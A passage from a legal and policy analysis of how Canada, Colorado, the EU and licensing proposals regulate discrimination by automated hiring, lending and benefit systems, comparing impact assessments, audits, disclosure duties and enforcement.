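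The deduction never lowers a system by more than one level, and a system with a raw score above about 89% stays at Level IV whatever its safeguards. This limit is sensible, but the safeguards also cover matters such as privacy, so a department can earn the deduction partly through steps that do nothing about discrimination. Consultation accounts for only ten of the 77 points, so a department could consult nobody and still qualify.

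Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question must choose the option with the lowest score. On a risk question, a department that has not checked whether its system works worse for some groups could therefore get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found that it does. A rule meant to encourage investigation should give the higher score to the department that has not checked.

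### What follows from the score

The level determines what the department has to do next. When Canada issued the directive in 2019, it required a human to make the final decision at Levels III and IV. The department's most senior official had to approve a Level III system, and the Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers, had to approve one at Level IV. Levels II to IV also require review by outside experts. According to the Government of Canada (2025), at least one expert must take part at Levels II and III. Under the 2019 terms, the extra safeguard point in the example would have removed the requirements for a final human decision and the senior official's approval.

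The duties are light at the lower levels. According to results published by the Government of Canada, one machine-learning tool in employment insurance needed a plain-language explanation of how it contributes to decisions, but no approval before it could operate. Some duties apply at every level, including legal advice, testing and monitoring of results, and a way for people to challenge decisions.

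Canada followed the environmental model in not banning any system because of its score, but improved on it by imposing stricter duties for worse results. The score also doesn't measure discrimination. The questions cover protected traits and how well the system works for different groups, and departments must separately analyse the effects on people of different genders and backgrounds, but the published score doesn't include selection rates. A woman refused a benefit by a Level III system would learn that the government considers the system high-impact, but not whether it refuses women more often than men.

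### How many assessments, and how good

Departments that have completed assessments include those for employment, transport and veterans, as well as the national police, according to *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024). In 2024 Joanna Redden of Western University in Ontario and her colleagues published a register of about 300 automated tools in Canadian government agencies. The federal government had published fewer than 20 assessments at the time. Comparing the two numbers overstates non-compliance, because the directive exempts systems still in testing and tools that play no part in decisions about individuals, so the missing assessments, like New York's missing audits, don't show who was breaking the rule.

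At least one case involved hiring. In 2021 *The Globe and Mail* reported that the Department of National Defence had used AI services to help choose executives, partly to increase diversity, without completing an impact assessment. Even a department that meant well could evidently overlook the rule or decide that it did not apply.

The government has also found faults in the process. A draft of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Report on the third review of the Directive on Automated Decision Making* listed expert review and the timing of publication among the problems to fix. The Secretariat's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024) then required the responsible official to approve the assessment, in addition to completing and publishing it. Departments must now also review their assessments on a schedule. Outsiders still don't routinely check the answers,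 though departments must be ready to produce supporting documents.

No assessment appears to have publicly stopped a system. Departments fill in the questionnaire at the design stage and again shortly before launch, but publish only the later version, so the public wouldn't see a first assessment that persuaded a department to abandon a model. The register contains only what departments wrote about the systems they decided to use, so it can't show whether assessments prevent harm.

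The directive doesn't apply to private employers, lenders or landlords. A federal bill that would have regulated companies' high-impact systems lapsed when Parliament's session ended in January 2025.

### Colorado's 2024 Act

Colorado tried to put similar duties on private companies and to add a duty that environmental law lacks. Its 2024 AI Act, Senate Bill 24-205, required developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems to use reasonable care to protect people from known or foreseeable risks of algorithmic discrimination. These were systems that made, or were a substantial factor in making, important decisions in areas such as employment, housing, lending and healthcare. According to the law firm Davis Polk, the act was the first comprehensive state law on AI.

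A deployer had to run a risk-management programme and carry out an impact assessment every year and within 90 days of a major modification, HR Dive reported when the governor signed the bill. The assessment had to cover the system's purpose and data, whether it posed a risk of discrimination, and what the deployer had done about that risk. The deployer didn't have to publish the assessment, but the attorney general could demand a copy. If a deployer discovered that its system had caused discrimination, it had to tell the attorney general within 90 days. Developers had a similar duty to report risks. Many deployers with fewer than 50 employees were exempt from the programme and the assessments.

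Under this law, if a company found an impact ratio of 0.75, had no good justification for the disparity and did nothing about it, the attorney general could argue that the company had failed to take reasonable care. The law set no numerical target, but it came closer to requiring companies to fix disparities than New York's audits or Canada's questionnaire did.

Two features might have weakened Colorado's law. If a company had done the required paperwork, the law presumed that it had taken reasonable care, and the attorney general had to prove otherwise. Edelman had described judges increasingly making that inference over decades, and Colorado wrote it into the statute from the start. The reporting duty also gave companies a reason not to look closely for discrimination, since they had to report only what they discovered. The required yearly assessment was meant to counter this, but a company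 could meet that requirement with a vague one.

Governor Jared Polis signed the bill with reservations and asked legislators to revise it before it took effect. He objected that it regulated the results of AI systems regardless of intent, which he described as a departure from laws that focus on intentional discrimination. He overstated the contrast, because disparate-impact law had covered unintentional discrimination in hiring since 1971.

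### The federal challenge and the repeal

Colorado postponed the Act from February to June 30, 2026, and in March a working group of industry experts, business representatives and consumer advocates proposed a replacement. Federal pressure was also growing. The Senate had voted 99 to 1 in July 2025 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, so the White House decided to challenge them in court. A December 2025 executive order created a task force to do this and threatened to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept such laws. The order cited Colorado's Act as an example, claiming that its ban on algorithmic discrimination could force models to produce false results.

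The AI company xAI sued Colorado on April 9, 2026. According to the National Law Review, xAI argued that the Act would make developers change their models' output to suit viewpoints the state preferred. It also argued that the Act's terms were too vague. The Justice Department joined the suit on April 24, the first time the federal government had tried to strike down a state AI law under the December order.

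The Justice Department (2026) argued that the constitutional guarantee of equal protection barred Colorado from requiring companies to prevent unintentional disparate impact, and from exempting systems that discriminate in order to increase diversity or redress past discrimination. The first argument resembles the one the department later made in its June opinion on Title VII and has the same weakness, because a company can often reduce a disparity by removing a faulty variable without treating anyone differently by race or sex. The diversity exemption was easier to challenge because it excused some unequal treatment that federal law might forbid. Colorado could have removed it without changing the rest of the Act.

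No court ruled on these arguments. On April 27 the U.S. District Court for the District of Colorado (2026) suspended the case's deadlines until the state finished its rules, including rules for any replacement law. Attorney General Phil Weiser confirmed that he would not enforce the 2024 Act over the summer, according to the law firm Lowenstein Sandler. On May 14 Polis signed Senate Bill 26-189, the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act (Colorado Department of Law, *Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Act Proposed Rules*, 2026).

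The lawsuit probably hastened the repeal but didn't start it, since the working group had published its proposal before xAI sued. The new Act replaces the old one on January 1, 2027. On paper, this leaves six months between the 2024 Act's start date and its replacement, but only the attorney general could enforce that Act, so no company has been held accountable for breaking it.

### The two laws compared

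The Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* removes every duty aimed at preventing discrimination and keeps most of those that inform the person affected.

| Duty | 2024 Act | 2026 Act |
|---|---|---|
| Prevent discrimination | Reasonable care by developers and deployers | None in this Act; existing discrimination laws apply |
| Risk programme | Yes, for deployers | No |
| Impact assessment | Every year and after major changes | No |
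| Report discrimination to the attorney general | Within 90 days of discovery | No |
| Notice before a decision | Use and purpose of the system | Use of the system; a prominent public notice is enough |
| Explanation after an adverse decision | Main reasons, the AI's contribution, and the type and source of data | Within 30 days, the decision and the software's role; further details on request |
| Correction | Incorrect personal data | Incorrect personal data, but not opinions, predictions or scores |
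| Human review | On appeal, if technically feasible | On request, if commercially reasonable |
| Enforcement | Attorney general only | Attorney general only |
| Right to a cure | No set period; a defence for some companies that found and fixed the problem themselves | 60 days to fix a violation, where possible, until 2030 |

The biggest loss for an individual is the explanation of the decision. The 2024 Act would have entitled a rejected job applicant to the main reasons for it. Under the new Act, the employer must describe the part its software played, which could mean stating that the software scored her résumé and a recruiter used the score. She can ask for the tool's name, version and developer, and the kinds of data it used. The employer may withhold trade secrets if it tells her it is doing so.

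Even this would have helped Derek Mobley, who had to infer from the time of a rejection that software was involved. A Colorado applicant with 100 rejections should learn within a month which of them software influenced, and could find out who made it. If the same developer's name kept appearing, she would know whom to sue. She would still lack statistics on other applicants, because the Act doesn't require anyone to collect them. Companies must keep records for three years to show that they complied with the Act, but since the Act doesn't require bias tests, it doesn't require records of them either.

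Human review would do little to reduce a disparity. Suppose one in ten of the 600 men and 700 women rejected by the hiring screen in the opening example asks for a review, and half of those succeed. Another 30 men and 35 women pass, and the impact ratio rises only from 0.75 to 0.78. The definition of review is reasonably strong, since the reviewer needs training, access to the evidence and the authority to change the decision, and must not simply defer to the software. But an employer can still refuse a review that is not commercially reasonable.

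The new Act does more for people who sue after the harm. It confirms that developers as well as deployers can be liable under Colorado's discrimination laws, the issue Mobley has been litigating against Workday under other laws. A developer is liable only if the customer used the tool as the developer intended or advertised and the tool materially influenced the decision. According to Bloomberg Government's *Colorado AI Bias Law Paused as Musk’s xAI Seeks Injunction*, the draft that Polis released in March would have held either the developer or the deployer liable, depending on how the deployer used the tool. The final Act divides liability by fault. If a court found the developer 70% responsible for a loss of $100,000, the developer would owe $70,000 and the deployer $30,000.

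The Act also voids contract terms that make one company pay for the other's discrimination. Suppliers often have more bargaining power than their customers and could use such terms to pass the cost of a biased model to employers that can't repair it. Compliance with the Act's duties is no defence to a discrimination claim. This is a clear improvement on the 2024 presumption, because a company can't point to its notices as proof that it treated people fairly.

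Colorado's law excludes advertising, so it wouldn't cover a system like the one Meta used to deliver housing ads. It also exempts many healthcare decisions, and insurers can mostly comply with it by following a separate state law.

### Vague duties or weak ones

Companies had a fair complaint about the 2024 Act's requirement of "reasonable care." Courts have long applied that standard to drivers and doctors, but they had no cases on how much care a company must take with a hiring model. An employer whose model had an impact ratio of 0.85 could not know whether it had to search for a fairer one or how much accuracy it should give up. Upstart and its outside monitor never settled that question. Companies would also have had to pay for yearly assessments, even for systems that had shown no problem.

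These are good arguments for clearer duties and more exemptions. Colorado could have required deployers to measure selection rates, set a ratio at which they had to look for alternatives, and let deployers of low-risk systems skip a year's assessment. Instead, it removed the assessments. An employer with an unjustified disparity may still be breaking discrimination law, but the 2026 Act doesn't require it to check for one, and a rejected applicant can't easily discover it.

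Selbst's work suggests that Colorado has also lost information. If companies were likely to treat the assessments as a formality, giving them up weakened prevention less than it might seem. But even mediocre assessments would have shown the attorney general which systems companies use and how they test them. Colorado dropped the requirement before collecting a year of documents, so its legislators will know little more about private systems when they next revise the law.

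Enforcement may also be weak. The legislature gave the Department of Law $46,190 for the 2026–27 fiscal year, based on 0.4 of a full-time post. Individuals can't sue over a missing notice or explanation. The cure period makes it less risky for companies to delay compliance, since one that has never sent an explanation could avoid any penalty by starting within 60 days of a warning, unless its violations were knowing or repeated. From 2028 the attorney general must report each year on the number of cases and cure periods.

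*A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026) explains that California privacy rules that also apply from January 1, 2027 cover fewer systems than Colorado's new Act, because the software must substantially replace human judgment, but generally let people opt out or appeal to a human. An employer need not offer either option if it uses the tool only to assess ability for hiring and the tool works without unlawful discrimination. An employer relying on this exception would want evidence that its tool meets that condition, so the rules encourage testing in a way that Colorado's new Act does not.

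### The rules due by January 1

Colorado's Act requires the attorney general to adopt rules on explanations, correction and human review by January 1, 2027. His first draft, published on August 11, extended duties to companies in the middle of the software supply chain, according to the legal blog Byte Back (2026). He promised a revision by September 23 in *Colorado Automated Decision-Making Technology & Chatbot Safety Rulemaking*, but it came out on October 6. A public hearing followed on October 26. He does not appear to have published a final version by early December. Davis Polk treats the Act's start date as depending on the rules, but the Act contains no such condition.

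The most disputed rule defines when software "materially influences" a decision, since the Act applies to an employer only if its software does. Software meets this test if its output was more than a trivial factor and affected the outcome. The test is broader than New York's. An employer that gives the software's score no more weight than other factors needs no audit in New York but would probably have to send notices in Colorado.

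Under the October draft, the state would presume influence if the decision-maker saw the output and reached a decision consistent with it. Crenshaw (2026), in *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, objected on behalf of the US Chamber of Commerce, a business federation, that this confuses correlation with causation. The objection has some merit, because a decision can match the output by chance. If a recruiter rejects 80% of applicants and software recommends rejecting 80%, the software will have recommended about 80% of her rejections even if she ignores it. But the employer could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that she reviewed the evidence independently. Only the employer knows how she used the output, so it makes sense to require the employer to produce the proof. New York's law doesn't require this.

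Another provision of the draft could matter more for discrimination than anything in the Act, because it treats a person's final score or rank as personal data that a company must hand over on request. Rejected applicants could compare scores, as the plaintiffs in *Kistler v. Eightfold AI* hope to do under credit-reporting law. The Act gives this right only to people with an adverse outcome, so rejected applicants would not have the scores of those who got the job, but they might still notice that older applicants with similar experience scored lower. Crenshaw wants companies to disclose only the kinds of data behind a score, arguing that people could use the scores to work out how a model operates. That risk is real for fraud detection, which the Act already largely exempts, but much smaller for one applicant's rank.

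Business groups also want more time. Law360's *Colo. AI Rules Face Calls For Longer Compliance Window* reported that technology and banking groups pressed the attorney general on the timetable and on conflicts with existing laws. Crenshaw asked for at least 12 months after the final rules, and for an analysis of their cost. Weiser's office has offered to focus first on "egregious and intentional violations", but his last term ends in January 2027 and the promise wouldn't bind his successor. The privacy group EPIC told the hearing that many of the draft rules would let deployers keep avoiding responsibility.

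The final rules will also restart the lawsuit. The court gave xAI 28 days after the rules are adopted to ask for an order blocking the law, so the deadline would fall in late January if Weiser finishes on the last permitted day. The Justice Department's main argument mostly no longer applies, because the new Act neither requires companies to prevent disparate impact nor exempts efforts to increase diversity. xAI could still argue that the state can't compel it to make disclosures, but courts have usually been more willing to uphold a duty to give customers plain facts than a duty to change a product's output.

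## The EU AI Act: checks before a system is sold or used

Colorado repealed its requirement to assess hiring software for discrimination before anyone had enforced it. The European Union has kept a similar requirement in its 2024 AI Act but postponed it to December 2027. Before selling a hiring tool, the developer must look for bias and declare that the tool complies with the Act. Usually nobody outside the company checks that declaration in advance, but authorities can inspect the tool later and order it off the market.

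### Gaps in European discrimination law

European law calls disparate impact "indirect discrimination". Zuiderveen Borgesius (2020), in *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence*, found that victims would have trouble bringing such claims over decisions made by algorithms. As in the United States, a rejected applicant or borrower usually can't see why the software refused her or how it treats other groups.

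Even with the figures, she would struggle to predict whether she would win. The organisation can defend its practice as a proportionate way to pursue a legitimate aim, and whether that defence succeeds depends on all the circumstances of the case.

Software can also disadvantage people in ways the law doesn't cover. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (Zuiderveen Borgesius, 2018), a study for the Council of Europe, pointed out that most discrimination statutes protect only certain traits, such as skin colour. An AI system can sort people into new classes that don't correlate with any protected trait. If a lender charged more to people who apply after midnight, and those people were spread evenly across protected groups, shift workers might pay more for credit without having a discrimination claim.

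The study concluded that Europe probably needed new rules, but it advised against regulating AI in general because its uses vary too much. The AI Act follows that advice only in part. Its main duties apply only to certain sensitive uses, but they are much the same for software that ranks job applicants as for software that scores borrowers.

### Which hiring tools are high-risk

Suppose a developer wants to sell European employers a tool that ranks job applications. *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke, shows the rules the developer would have to follow. Under Article 2, they apply even to a company based outside the EU if employers use the tool's output in the EU.

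According to National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), Article 6 makes a system high-risk if its use appears in Annex III, which includes employment, education, credit assessment and law enforcement. In hiring, the list covers software that filters applications, evaluates candidates or targets job advertisements, so it includes the targeting of job ads on platforms such as Facebook. New York City's law doesn't cover those ads. Annex III doesn't mention housing ads or tenant screening, though a tenant score like SafeRent's might count as a credit score.

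A developer can claim an exemption if its tool poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights. The tool must do one of four things: perform a narrow procedural task, improve work a person has finished, look for patterns in past decisions without replacing human judgement, or prepare material for someone else's assessment. A program that converts résumés into a common format could qualify. A ranking tool almost certainly couldn't, because the exemption never covers profiling, which in EU law includes automatically evaluating someone's likely performance at work.

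The developer decides for itself whether its tool qualifies for the exemption. An employer in New York can make a similar decision without telling anyone, but the AI Act requires the developer to write down its reasoning, give it to authorities on request and register the exempt tool in an EU database. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (European Parliament and Council of the EU, 2026, Regulation 2026/1744) kept this registration but removed the summary of the developer's grounds from the entry. An outsider will be able to see which of the four conditions the developer relied on, but not why it thought the tool met that condition.

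### What the developer has to check

Article 9 requires the developer of a high-risk tool to identify foreseeable risks to fundamental rights and reduce them through the tool's design. The developer then judges whether the remaining risk is acceptable. It must test the tool before selling it, using measures and thresholds it has chosen in advance. The Act requires these to suit the tool's purpose but doesn't specify any. If the developer sets the minimum impact ratio at 0.7, a tool that passes women at 0.75 times the men's rate meets the developer's own standard. An authority could later object that the threshold was too low.

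The developer must reduce risks as far as "technically feasible", which could matter in a dispute like the one between Upstart and its monitor. If retraining the tool would raise the ratio from 0.75 to 0.89 but make the tool slightly less accurate, the change is feasible, so on a literal reading the developer has to make it. But under Article 9 the developer must also strike an appropriate balance between the Act's requirements, which include an appropriate level of accuracy. No court has decided how much accuracy a developer must give up.

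Article 10 requires the developer to use training and test data that are relevant, sufficiently representative and as free of errors as possible. The developer must examine the data for biases likely to lead to unlawful discrimination and take appropriate measures against any it finds. It must also consider what the data are supposed to measure, including the choice of what makes a "good" employee.

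This check could catch a mistake like the one a British medical school made in the 1980s, when it used its past admission decisions to build a program that sorted applicants. Zuiderveen Borgesius recounts that the program discriminated against women and people with an immigrant background because the staff who made those decisions had done so. A developer following Article 10 would have to ask whether the decisions were a fair measure of who should study medicine. The check may do less when the data is accurate. For example, a developer could call Evolv's figures on commuting distance unbiased because the correlation with staff turnover was real.

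Article 13 requires the developer to give employers instructions that include, "when appropriate", how well the tool performs for specific groups. The developer must also put the instructions in the public EU database, so a job applicant could in principle read them. This might become one of the Act's more useful disclosures, but the words "when appropriate" give the developer room to leave the figures out. Any figures would come from the developer's own tests, not from a particular employer's applicants.

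### Human oversight and the employer's duties

Article 14 requires the developer to design the tool so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, override its output and stop it. They must also be able to stay alert to automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a computer's advice. Zuiderveen Borgesius writes that people do this because the advice seems rational and because following it lets them avoid responsibility.

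Article 26 requires the employer to assign this work to people with the necessary training and authority. They may correct individual mistakes, but the employer can find a disparity only by counting the results by sex, which the Act doesn't expressly require. The employer must monitor the tool's operation according to the developer's instructions, so whether it makes this count depends largely on whether the instructions include it.

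The employer must also tell applicants that it is using a high-risk system. It must keep the tool's automatic logs for a period suited to the tool's purpose, but the minimum is only six months. An applicant who sues a year later may find that the record of her ranking is gone. California, by contrast, requires employers to keep such data for four years.

Under Article 25, an employer also takes on the duties of a provider, the Act's word for a developer, if it puts its own name on the tool or substantially modifies it. Switching on a feature that the developer had planned for probably wouldn't count as a substantial modification. The Act therefore gives most of the responsibility for bias in the scores to the company that built the tool. Derek Mobley is still trying to establish that allocation in his case against Workday.

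### Who assesses the tool

Before selling the tool, the developer must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. Article 43 determines who carries it out.

| System | Who assesses it |
|---|---|
| Hiring, education, credit and most other uses in Annex III | The developer alone |
| Biometric systems, if the developer has fully applied official standards | The developer or an outside body, as the developer chooses |
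| Other biometric systems | An outside body |
| AI in products such as medical devices | Whoever the law on that product requires, which may be an outside body |

The ranking tool's developer therefore checks for itself whether the tool complies with the Act. It signs a declaration of conformity, attaches the CE mark also used on toys and appliances, registers the tool and keeps its documents for ten years. No authority has to approve the tool first, whereas proposals to license such systems would require approval.

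The developer examines the tool after training and before use, the stage that Gillis and colleagues thought most promising, but in their model the regulator did the inspecting. New York requires an independent auditor, who may see only a spreadsheet of results. The European developer can examine everything, but it has a commercial reason to be satisfied with what it finds.

Article 43 lets the European Commission, the EU's executive, later require outside assessment of hiring tools and other uses in Annex III, after considering how well self-assessment prevents harm and whether enough qualified bodies exist. A sudden requirement might well produce weak audits like those in New York, so there is a case for waiting, provided someone collects evidence on how well self-assessment works.

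Technical standards will also affect how strict the assessment is. A developer that follows an official EU standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers, as the commentary *EU Artificial Intelligence Act* explains. If a standard only requires developers to measure disparities, a developer could find a large one and still be presumed to comply. The Commission can write its own specifications if the standards don't adequately address fundamental rights.

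### The fundamental rights impact assessment

Some deployers must do a separate assessment under Article 27 before they first use a high-risk system. The duty covers public bodies, private organisations that provide public services, and companies that use AI to assess people's credit or to price life and health insurance. Most private employers are exempt. A public hospital would need an assessment to use the ranking tool. A private bank would need one for its lending model but not for the ranking tool.

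The hospital would have to describe how it will use the tool, for how long and how often. It would also have to list the groups likely to be affected and the specific harms they might suffer. Finally, it would have to explain how staff will oversee the tool and what the hospital will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. Article 27 doesn't require selection rates, so the hospital could mention a risk to older applicants without testing whether the tool ranks them lower.

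The hospital must then send a completed questionnaire to the market surveillance authority, the national body that polices products on sale. The Commission's AI Office has to write the template. The hospital can reuse an earlier assessment for a similar case, or one by the developer. Since the 2026 amendment, it can also refer to the assessment that data protection law already requires. This avoids duplicate work, but an assessment built from other people's documents may contain little about the hospital's own applicants.

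Article 27 doesn't forbid the hospital to use the tool, even if the hospital finds a high risk. The hospital doesn't have to wait for the authority's reply, and the authority doesn't have to give one. Unlike Canada's questionnaire, the European one has no score that triggers stricter duties. In this respect it resembles the environmental reviews from which impact assessments developed.

Other rules may still stop the hospital. Under Article 26, a deployer must suspend a system if it has reason to think that using it as instructed may present a risk to fundamental rights. EU product law defines such a risk as one that goes beyond what is reasonable and acceptable. A hospital that recorded a serious, unsolved risk of discrimination would struggle to explain why it kept using the system. Data protection law also requires an organisation to consult the data protection authority before processing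 personal data if a high risk would remain despite its safeguards, and the authority can ban the processing. Both rules give the hospital a reason to describe its risks as moderate.

The penalty for skipping the assessment depends on national law, since the Act's list of fines doesn't include Article 27. *Fundamental Rights Impact Assessments in the EU's AI Act* argues that Article 27 sets only a minimum for public bodies, so national authorities can scrutinise a system more rigorously before public bodies use it. But the duties on developers are the same throughout the EU, because the Act is meant to let AI products move freely between countries. Article 2 also allows national laws that protect workers better when employers use AI.

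### Powers to inspect and withdraw

The Act also gives companies and authorities duties and powers that don't depend on the quality of an assessment.

| Article | Who acts | When | What follows |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | Developer | It has reason to think its system breaks the Act | It must immediately correct, withdraw, disable or recall the system |
| 21 and 74 | Market surveillance authority | It needs to check compliance | The developer must provide documents, logs and data, and in limited cases source code |
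| 77 | Equality body or similar agency | It needs the material for its work | It gets documents through the market surveillance authority, and can ask for a test of the system if they aren't enough |
| 79 | Market surveillance authority | It has sufficient reason to think a system presents a risk | It evaluates the system and orders the company to fix any breach of the Act |
| 99 | National authority or court | A company has broken its main duties | A fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |

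Article 20 creates a duty to remedy, which New York's law lacks, but the duty applies only to breaches of the Act. A disparity alone does not trigger it, so a developer that considers a ratio of 0.75 acceptable will see no breach to correct until an authority disagrees.

Under the European Commission's *Article 79*, the authority then orders the company to correct the system, withdraw it from sale or recall it from customers, normally within 15 working days. The company must fix every copy it has supplied in the EU. If it doesn't, the authority can ban the system in its own country and notify the others. The ban counts as justified if neither the Commission nor another national authority objects within three months. One national authority could therefore change a tool for employers across Europe, as the settlement with Meta changed housing ads across the United States.

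Article 77 lets equality bodies, the public agencies that enforce discrimination law, obtain evidence before any victim has come forward. Originally they could request a company's documents directly. The European Parliament and Council of the EU changed this, and equality bodies now request documents through the market surveillance authority, which must get them from the company if necessary. The extra step could cause delays, but equality bodies keep any direct powers they have under other laws.

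The AI Office supervises AI built into the largest online platforms, which would include Facebook's delivery of job ads. It also supervises most systems whose maker also built the underlying general-purpose model. It can act without a complaint, enter business premises, copy records and order a company to explain its system. If the company refuses, the office can charge the company up to 5% of its average daily turnover for each day of delay. The law provides for adequate resources for the office but doesn't specify an amount.

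For a developer with a turnover of €2 billion, the maximum fine under Article 99 would be €60 million, far above the penalties in New York's audit law. For smaller firms, the maximum is the lower of the two limits, and the 2026 amendment extended this rule to mid-sized firms. A mid-sized developer with a turnover of €100 million now faces a fine of at most €3 million instead of €15 million.

The rejected applicant can complain to the authority under Article 85. Under Article 86, she can ask the employer to explain the tool's role in a decision that significantly harmed her. Neither article entitles her to compensation or to figures on other applicants, so she would still need discrimination law to recover what she lost.

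### Can a tool comply and still discriminate?

A developer that followed all the required steps would probably comply with the Act even if its tool passed women at 75% of the rate for men. Articles 9 and 10 require developers to look for bias and take appropriate measures, but not to achieve any particular result.

A bad result would still make compliance harder to defend. Article 9 requires the developer to consider data from the tool's use, so a developer that learns of the ratio and ignores it is no longer following the process. The Act also defines a "serious incident" to include a breach of EU rules that protect fundamental rights. An employer that found its tool had discriminated unlawfully would have to report this to the developer and the authority. But someone must first establish that the disparity was unlawful, which victims already find difficult.

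Under Article 82, if a system complies with the Act but still presents a risk to fundamental rights, the authority must require the company to remove that risk. A discriminatory result therefore does not automatically breach the Act, but the company can still be made to change its tool. On paper, this goes further than New York's audits or Colorado's new law. Its weakness is that the Act does not specify how large a disparity is unacceptable, so the authority has to decide.

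An employer can't use the developer's declaration of conformity as a defence to a discrimination claim. Judges might still treat the declaration as a sign of fairness, a tendency Edelman described in American courts. That would be unwise, since the company selling the tool wrote the declaration.

### The delay to December 2027

The duties on hiring tools were due to apply from August 2, 2026. Regulation 2026/1744, which took effect on July 27, 2026, postponed the start date to December 2, 2027 for the stand-alone systems in Annex III, including hiring tools. For high-risk AI in products, it postponed the date from August 2027 to August 2, 2028.

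The European Parliament and Council of the EU gave two main reasons. Technical standards and official guidance were late, so companies would have had to work out the requirements themselves, at greater cost. Many countries had also been slow to set up the authorities that would supervise companies. The European Commission had held a public consultation and asked a panel of small businesses what they needed.

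These reasons justify some delay, especially for small developers, but 16 months is a long time for applicants to go without the checks. Companies can calculate selection rates without a European standard, so the EU could have kept a simple duty to measure and record them while it postponed the rest. The standards may also not be ready by the new date, and companies could then make the same argument again.

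The delay also increases the number of tools that escape the Act's high-risk duties. Under Article 111, these duties don't apply to a system that is already on the market when they take effect, unless its design later changes significantly. Because one sale is enough to put a system on the market, a developer could supply a single employer in November 2027 and then sell the same tool to 500 others in 2028 without a conformity assessment. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case, but those intended for private employers have no such deadline.

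Hiring software changes often, so many tools may lose this exemption quickly. But if retraining counts as a significant change, a developer that retrains a model to remove a bias would take on all the Act's duties, which it could avoid by leaving the bias alone. The Commission could prevent this by making clear that such corrections don't count.

The high-risk duties have no enforcement record yet. No developer has had to declare a hiring tool compliant, and no authority has used these powers to withdraw one for discrimination. The evidence so far covers only what the law allows, and New York's experience suggests that authorities may not use all their powers.

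### Sensitive data for detecting bias

The same regulation immediately made it easier to test software for some kinds of discrimination. EU data protection law restricts the use of "special categories" of personal data, including ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, so a company that obeys the law may be unable to check whether its software disadvantages the people the restriction is meant to protect. Sex and age are not special categories, so developers could already compare men with women or older applicants with younger ones, but comparisons by ethnicity or disability were much harder.

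The original Act let developers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias. The new Article 4a extends this permission to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI. The European Parliament and Council of the EU reasoned that bias can also arise from how a deployer uses a system and can occur in systems outside the high-risk category. The change is sensible for hiring, because the employer usually has the applicants' data, which the developer often lacks.

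Article 4a imposes strict conditions because more companies will hold information that could itself be used to discriminate. A company must show that other data, such as artificial or anonymised records, wouldn't work. It must limit who can see the sensitive data, record why it needed them, and delete them once it has corrected the bias or reached the end of the storage period.

One of the article's conditions is that the company can't pass the sensitive data to anyone else or give them access, which may obstruct the testing the article is meant to allow. An employer could itself compare results by ethnicity, but it might not be able to send the records to an outside auditor or to the developer, which is the company able to retrain the model. The employer could share group totals, which would reveal a disparity but often not its cause.

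Even with this permission, an employer may have no data to analyse. Applicants may decline to state their ethnicity, as many do in New York, and some employers have never asked. For the newly included companies, Article 4a states that it creates no obligation to look for bias, so an employer that prefers not to know doesn't have to collect the data.

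## Licensing: the proposals and the example of insurance

Under the EU AI Act, the developer of a hiring tool will usually decide for itself whether the tool is fit to sell. Under a licensing system, a public authority would decide, and using the tool before it was approved would be illegal. Governments already regulate new medicines this way. Licensing software that ranks job applicants or prices loans is still mostly an idea in law journals. But American states license insurance companies, and Colorado has used that power to regulate insurers' algorithms.

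### What a licence changes

Licensing moves the burden of proof from the rejected applicant to the developer. An applicant who sues without knowing the selection rates will probably lose. Under licensing, an authority could refuse a licence to a developer that had not measured those rates.

The authority can also attach limits to its permission, or withdraw it later. It might approve a résumé screen only for sales jobs and only at the cutoff the developer tested. *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence* (Malgieri and Pasquale, 2023) gives an example from health. Researchers found that people who searched heavily for information about Parkinson's disease had earlier moved their computer mouse with tremors too slight for a human to notice. The authority could let doctors infer the disease from these tremors for early diagnosis, but forbid the inference to companies that would use it against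 people.

The US government reviews advanced AI models before their release. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls this licensing in practice, but the review does not concern discrimination.

### An agency modelled on drug regulation

The best-known American proposal, Tutt's *An FDA for Algorithms* (2017), is modeled on the Food and Drug Administration (FDA). In 1937 a Tennessee company sold a medicine containing a chemical used as antifreeze. The company had not tested the medicine for toxicity, and more than 100 people died. Congress responded in 1938 by letting the FDA review new drugs before sale. Tutt expected dangerous algorithms to create similar pressure for regulation, and wanted a federal agency in place before that happened.

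The comparison is imperfect for discrimination because investigators could trace the poisoned patients, but nobody can easily identify the people an algorithm wrongly turned down. This makes an early check more useful, but it also makes a public outcry for one less likely.

Tutt's agency would sort algorithms by how predictable and explainable they are, and leave most alone. It could set standards for testing and design, require disclosure, and require approval of the most opaque and dangerous systems before use. Companies that sold an unapproved algorithm, or used an approved one for another purpose, would face penalties. Sorting by complexity suits self-driving cars better than hiring. Duke Power's aptitude tests and diploma requirement were entirely predictable, and a simple scoring formula could exclude people just as effectively while escaping review.

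For hiring software, Tutt offered a sample standard based on the four-fifths rule. With 95% confidence, the pool of favoured applicants must not underrepresent any protected group by more than 20%. On a strict reading, the developer must show that the tool's true impact ratio is at least 0.8, allowing for chance. Suppose a developer tests its tool on 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and 400 of the men pass. About 352 women would have to pass, a measured ratio of 0.88. If the developer tested only 20 men and 20 women, a tool that passed eight of each would fail, because so small a sample is compatible with a true ratio as low as 0.53. Small samples therefore make this standard harder for the developer to meet, whereas in a lawsuit they usually help the employer.

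The sample standard doesn't require anyone to explain a disparity. Tutt thought tracing discrimination to its source could be nearly impossible, since the cause might be a programming error, the training data, discrimination in society or bad luck. An authority that looks only at results can avoid that problem. But the standard has no exception for a disparity that the employer can justify, so it is stricter than Title VII as courts apply it.

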